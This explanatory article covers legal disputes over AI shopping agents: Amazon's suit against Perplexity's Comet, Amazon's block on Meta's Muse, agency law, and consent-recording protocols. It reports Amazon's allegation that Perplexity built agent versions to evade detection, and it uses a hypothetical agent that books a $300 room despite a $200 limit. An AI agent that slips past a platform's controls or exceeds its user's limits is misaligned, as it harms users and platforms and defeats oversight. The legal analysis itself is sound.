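Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, with an AI assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity goes back to November 2024. According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon's complaint alleges that Perplexity's earlier "Buy with Pro" tool placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. In a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Amazon (2025) wrote that this risked making returns difficult for customers. Amazon said Perplexity had agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the companies reached terms, then sent agents into customers' own accounts without telling Amazon. Amazon says it detected Comet in August 2025 and that Perplexity responded with new versions designed to avoid detection.

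Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 US anti-hacking statute that prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. It made a similar claim under California law. Perplexity replied that customers' login details stayed on their own devices and never reached Perplexity's servers.

On 9 March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity from using Comet's agent to shop on Amazon, as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reported. Pattison and colleagues read this ruling as a step towards requiring authorisation from both the user and the platform. The ruling extended an earlier case against Power Ventures, which had continued to access Facebook with its users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. The court there held that the users' permission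 was no longer enough.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the ban on 4 August. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that the decision depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the customer's computer and communicates with Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The court concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. It also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal statutes narrowly, because a broader reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution. On 10 September, the court left its decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

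The court did not decide whether a customer's permission overrides Amazon's refusal. It had no need to, because Perplexity doesn't need Amazon's authorisation under the CFAA if it doesn't access Amazon's computers at all. The law firm Pearl Cohen notes that the court disclaimed any "new legal regime governing agentic AI" and did not restrict Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. The result might also be different for an agent that contacts Amazon from its developer's servers.

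Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin reports that it relies more on contract law than on hacking law, and that it accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had narrowed the lawsuit but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). At this stage a judge decides only whether the claims would succeed if Amazon's allegations were true, so Amazon still has to prove those allegations.

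### Amazon blocks Muse

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 as a personal agent that can send emails, fill in forms and shop. On the evening of 20 September, people who sent it to Amazon began to see a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use. Meta had declined Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse.

The companies' accounts differ, although they contradict each other less than they first appear to.

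| Subject | Amazon's account | Meta's account |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Meta never told Amazon that Muse would access its store | Meta did not respond to reporters' questions about the block |
| Identification | Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing | Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity" |
| Passwords | Muse appears to capture and store them | They go into secure storage, where Muse can use them but not see them |
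| Control over the agent | Muse can reach account pages and order histories without Amazon's knowledge | Muse asks users before sensitive actions, and a second agent, Sentinel, approves whatever it sends online |

Both accounts of how passwords are handled may be true, because Meta denies that the agent can see them but doesn't deny storing them. Meta made its statements when it launched Muse, before Amazon blocked the agent. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* describes the safeguards and reports that the companies were in direct talks and that Amazon wouldn't comment on possible legal action.

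Pattison and colleagues' principles require agents to identify themselves, which favours Amazon on this point. SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace* reports that Amazon's terms require an agent to include a short text identifier in its web requests, but any program can copy this text. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine compares the requirement to asking visitors to state their names at an unmonitored door, and argues for signed credentials that identify both the agent and the person who authorised it.

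Amazon might have refused Muse even if Muse had identified itself. Search Engine Journal examined Amazon's robots.txt, a file that lists which automated visitors may read a website, and found 99 named agents that Amazon refuses entirely, including GoogleAgent-Shopping. The file can't enforce these refusals, and many of the 99 collect data rather than shop. Still, a developer who expects a refusal has a reason to keep its agent anonymous, and that anonymity gives Amazon a better reason to refuse it. Amazon does at least follow the rule it wants for others, since its own agent for shopping at other stores identifies itself and lets brands opt out.

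Little in current US law would force Amazon to admit Muse. Pattison and colleagues concede that antitrust law generally doesn't require companies to help competitors. They think the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might treat covert blocking as deceptive, but Amazon blocked Muse openly. They would prefer new legislation, and say a draft bill that Senator Mark Warner released in June 2026 is close to their own proposals.

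The customer is in the weakest position. Search Engine Journal points out that Amazon's Conditions of Use are a contract with the shopper, not with Meta. Treating an agent as just the customer's means of access protects its developer under the CFAA, but it also makes the customer responsible for any breach of the terms. If Alice's booking service bans agents, it may close her account for something the developer built her agent to do.

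### Who pays for a $300 room?

Suppose the booking service does accept agents, and Alice's agent books a room for $300 despite her $200 limit. The booking could bind her on any of three grounds under the common law of agency, which developed for people and companies acting for others.

| Ground | What it requires | The $300 room |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | The agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that it may do this | Missing, because Alice set a limit of $200 |
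| Apparent authority | The outsider reasonably believes that the agent may do this, because of something the principal has said or done | Possible if Alice's token permitted bookings in general, but unlikely if the service could read the limit |
| Ratification | The principal accepts the act afterwards, knowing the important facts | Likely if Alice learns the price and uses the room anyway |

If none of these applies, Alice owes nothing, and the service loses the $300 unless it can rent the room to someone else. If the booking binds her, she pays $300, which is $100 more than she agreed to spend. She can't keep the room and ratify only the first $200, because ratification covers the whole transaction.

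A human agent who had caused this loss might have to compensate Alice for ignoring her instructions, or the service for claiming authority the agent didn't have. Software has no money and can't be sued, so whoever bears the loss would have to pursue a company, such as the developer of Alice's agent, whose terms may exclude or cap its liability. If Alice's agent had passed the job to a booking agent run by another firm, that firm could be an agent in the legal sense, and Alice or the service might have a claim against it.

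Courts may not apply agency law to the software. Pattison and colleagues describe an AI agent both as a delegate and as a tool like a browser. The two descriptions support the same conclusion about access to a website, but they lead to different results for the $300 room. Alice may be able to reject the booking if the agent is a delegate, because a delegate can exceed its authority. If the agent is a tool, the booking would be her own, as if she had clicked on the wrong room. She would then have to rely on the law of mistake, which usually helps only in limited circumstances, such as when the service had reason to know of her error. The Ninth Circuit treated Comet as the customer's tool, but only in applying anti-hacking law.

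How the agent gained access also matters. If it impersonated Alice by using her password, she would struggle to show that the service should have suspected anything.

Under the E-SIGN Act, a US federal statute from 2000, a contract isn't invalid just because software took part in making it, as long as the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't specify when the action of a language model that has ignored its instructions is attributable to its user.

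### Putting terms and consent on record

Some disputes would be easier to resolve if both sides had a reliable record of what the agent agreed to. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which runs private alternatives to court, has launched the Legal Context Protocol (LCP) with the software company Integra Ledger and a coalition that includes Google and IBM. The AAA describes it as an open standard that makes legal terms, consent and dispute resolution "discoverable and verifiable" when agents transact for people and organisations, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*. Payment protocols record what someone paid and identity systems record who acted, and LCP is meant to add the terms of the transaction, the governing law and how to resolve disputes. Any organisation with a web server can adopt it without using a blockchain.

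If the booking service used LCP, Alice's agent could find the cancellation terms before booking, and neither side could easily claim later that they had been different. The record could also show that the parties had chosen arbitration under a particular state's law.

| Question about the $300 room | Could an LCP record settle it? |
|---|---|
| Which terms did the service offer? | Largely |
| Did the agent accept them? | Largely |
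| Which law and which procedure did the terms specify? | Yes |
| Did the agent have authority to accept them for Alice? | No, unless the record also includes her grant |
| Are the terms fair enough to enforce? | No |
| Who has to pay for the agent's mistake? | Only if the terms cover it and bind the party concerned |

The fourth question affects the others because an arbitration clause binds Alice only if she agreed to it, and her agent may have lacked authority to accept arbitration, just as it may have lacked authority to spend $300. US courts, rather than arbitrators, generally decide whether someone agreed to arbitrate, so the case could start in court even with a perfect record of the clause. The AAA charges for arbitration, so it has a financial interest in terms that send disputes to it.

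Another protocol, x401, addresses the missing grant. Its developer, the identity company Proof, says any online service can use x401 to request proof of who authorised an agent's actions. If that proof included the $200 limit, the service could refuse the $300 booking before any dispute arose. Neither protocol would require a service to accept agents. Amazon could use LCP to publish a ban on Muse in machine-readable form, but a court would still have to decide whether the ban was enforceable and against whom.
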